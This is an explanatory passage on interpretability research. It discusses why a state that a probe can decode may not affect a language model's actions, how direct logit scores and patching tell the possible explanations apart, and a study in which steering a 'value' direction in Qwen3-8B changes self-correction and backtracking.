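When a probe can decode a state but the model doesn't act on it, there are at least four possible explanations. The table shows the direct score and intervention result to expect in each case.

| Explanation | Direct score for the action | Effect of changing the state |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the state but never uses it | About zero | No effect on the action, even if later layers can't compensate |
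| The state supports the action, but other contributions outweigh it | Positive, if the support is direct | The action's logit changes, but the action may not |
| The state affects the action by another route | Can be zero or have the wrong sign | The action's logit changes through later layers |
| Only the probe combines the information into this state | Uninformative | Removing the probe's direction changes the probe's output but not the action |

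A direct score is most useful for finding a state that other contributions outweigh. Hazard features might add 3 logits in favour of urgent advice while routine advice still leads by 2. Basu and colleagues counted only changed answers, so they couldn't have detected such a contribution. Late layers might also cancel the support, as they seem to do with reports of injected thoughts in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Earlier components would then have positive scores and later ones negative scores.

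A direct logit attribution score near zero is harder to interpret. The model may not use the state, or later layers may still need to transform the information before it can affect the output, as in the transformers that learned to abort a plan. Distinguishing these cases requires patching or steering the state and measuring the action's logit.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the intervention for ruling out a state that exists only for the probe. In the clinical study, researchers could compare pairs of messages that differ in one medical detail, such as a drug that is dangerous only in pregnancy. The probe could then no longer rely on the source or style of a message to detect the hazard. Patching activations between the two messages would show whether the model's advice depends on the same difference.

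Qwen raised the alarm for 45.1% of hazardous clinical messages and 15.6% of benign ones, so it doesn't ignore everything related to hazards. These results don't show which of the other explanations accounts for the hazardous messages it missed.

Direct scores would be simplest to compute in the grid world, where Okcu and colleagues already measured the logits of all four moves at a fixed position. Their main analyses use probes, reports and interventions instead. The main analyses by Yu and colleagues don't include direct scores either. The scores would be less useful there because the model acknowledges the conflict one turn before it gives the recommendation.

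### A decoded state that changes self-correction

Steering a decoded state sometimes does change the model's behavior. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed.

They used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns from feedback whether it succeeded. They took the first paragraph after the assistant discovers the rule and computed the average activation before and after the text that satisfies the rule, then subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average. At layers 21 and 22, the resulting direction distinguished the two parts of a paragraph with an AUROC above 95% on 25 new rules.

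The direction also tracked confidence in mathematics. The projection of Qwen's activations onto it dropped just before the model wrote words such as "Wait" or "Actually" and reconsidered its approach. Steering towards low value increased this backtracking, and steering towards high value reduced it. High-value steering also made the model more likely to say yes when asked whether its answer would be correct, and less likely when asked whether it would be incorrect, so the steering wasn't just promoting the word "yes".

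The state could also change behaviour without steering. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer particular words, which raised the words' value along this direction. When asked to use the preferred words as names in a program, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as they did under high-value steering. Words that a model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect.

These interventions covered more of the text than the unsuccessful ones in the grid world. Jiang and colleagues steered every token and looked for backtracking anywhere in a long solution, while Okcu and colleagues edited at most 12 tokens and measured the next choice.

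It isn't clear how the value direction produces backtracking. When the direction is projected onto the vocabulary, the 30 highest-scoring tokens include "again" and Chinese expressions for "figure out a way" and "go further", but not "Wait" or "Actually". The paper doesn't list the tokens at the low-value end, where words that signal backtracking would be if the effect were direct. Scoring the direction against "Wait" would show whether low value raises that token directly or mainly through later layers.

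The same direction had no comparable effect when Jiang and colleagues asked the model to pick a word from a list. Raising the value of one option in the user's message didn't make the model pick it more often. But a direction built by comparing paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback raised the selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%.
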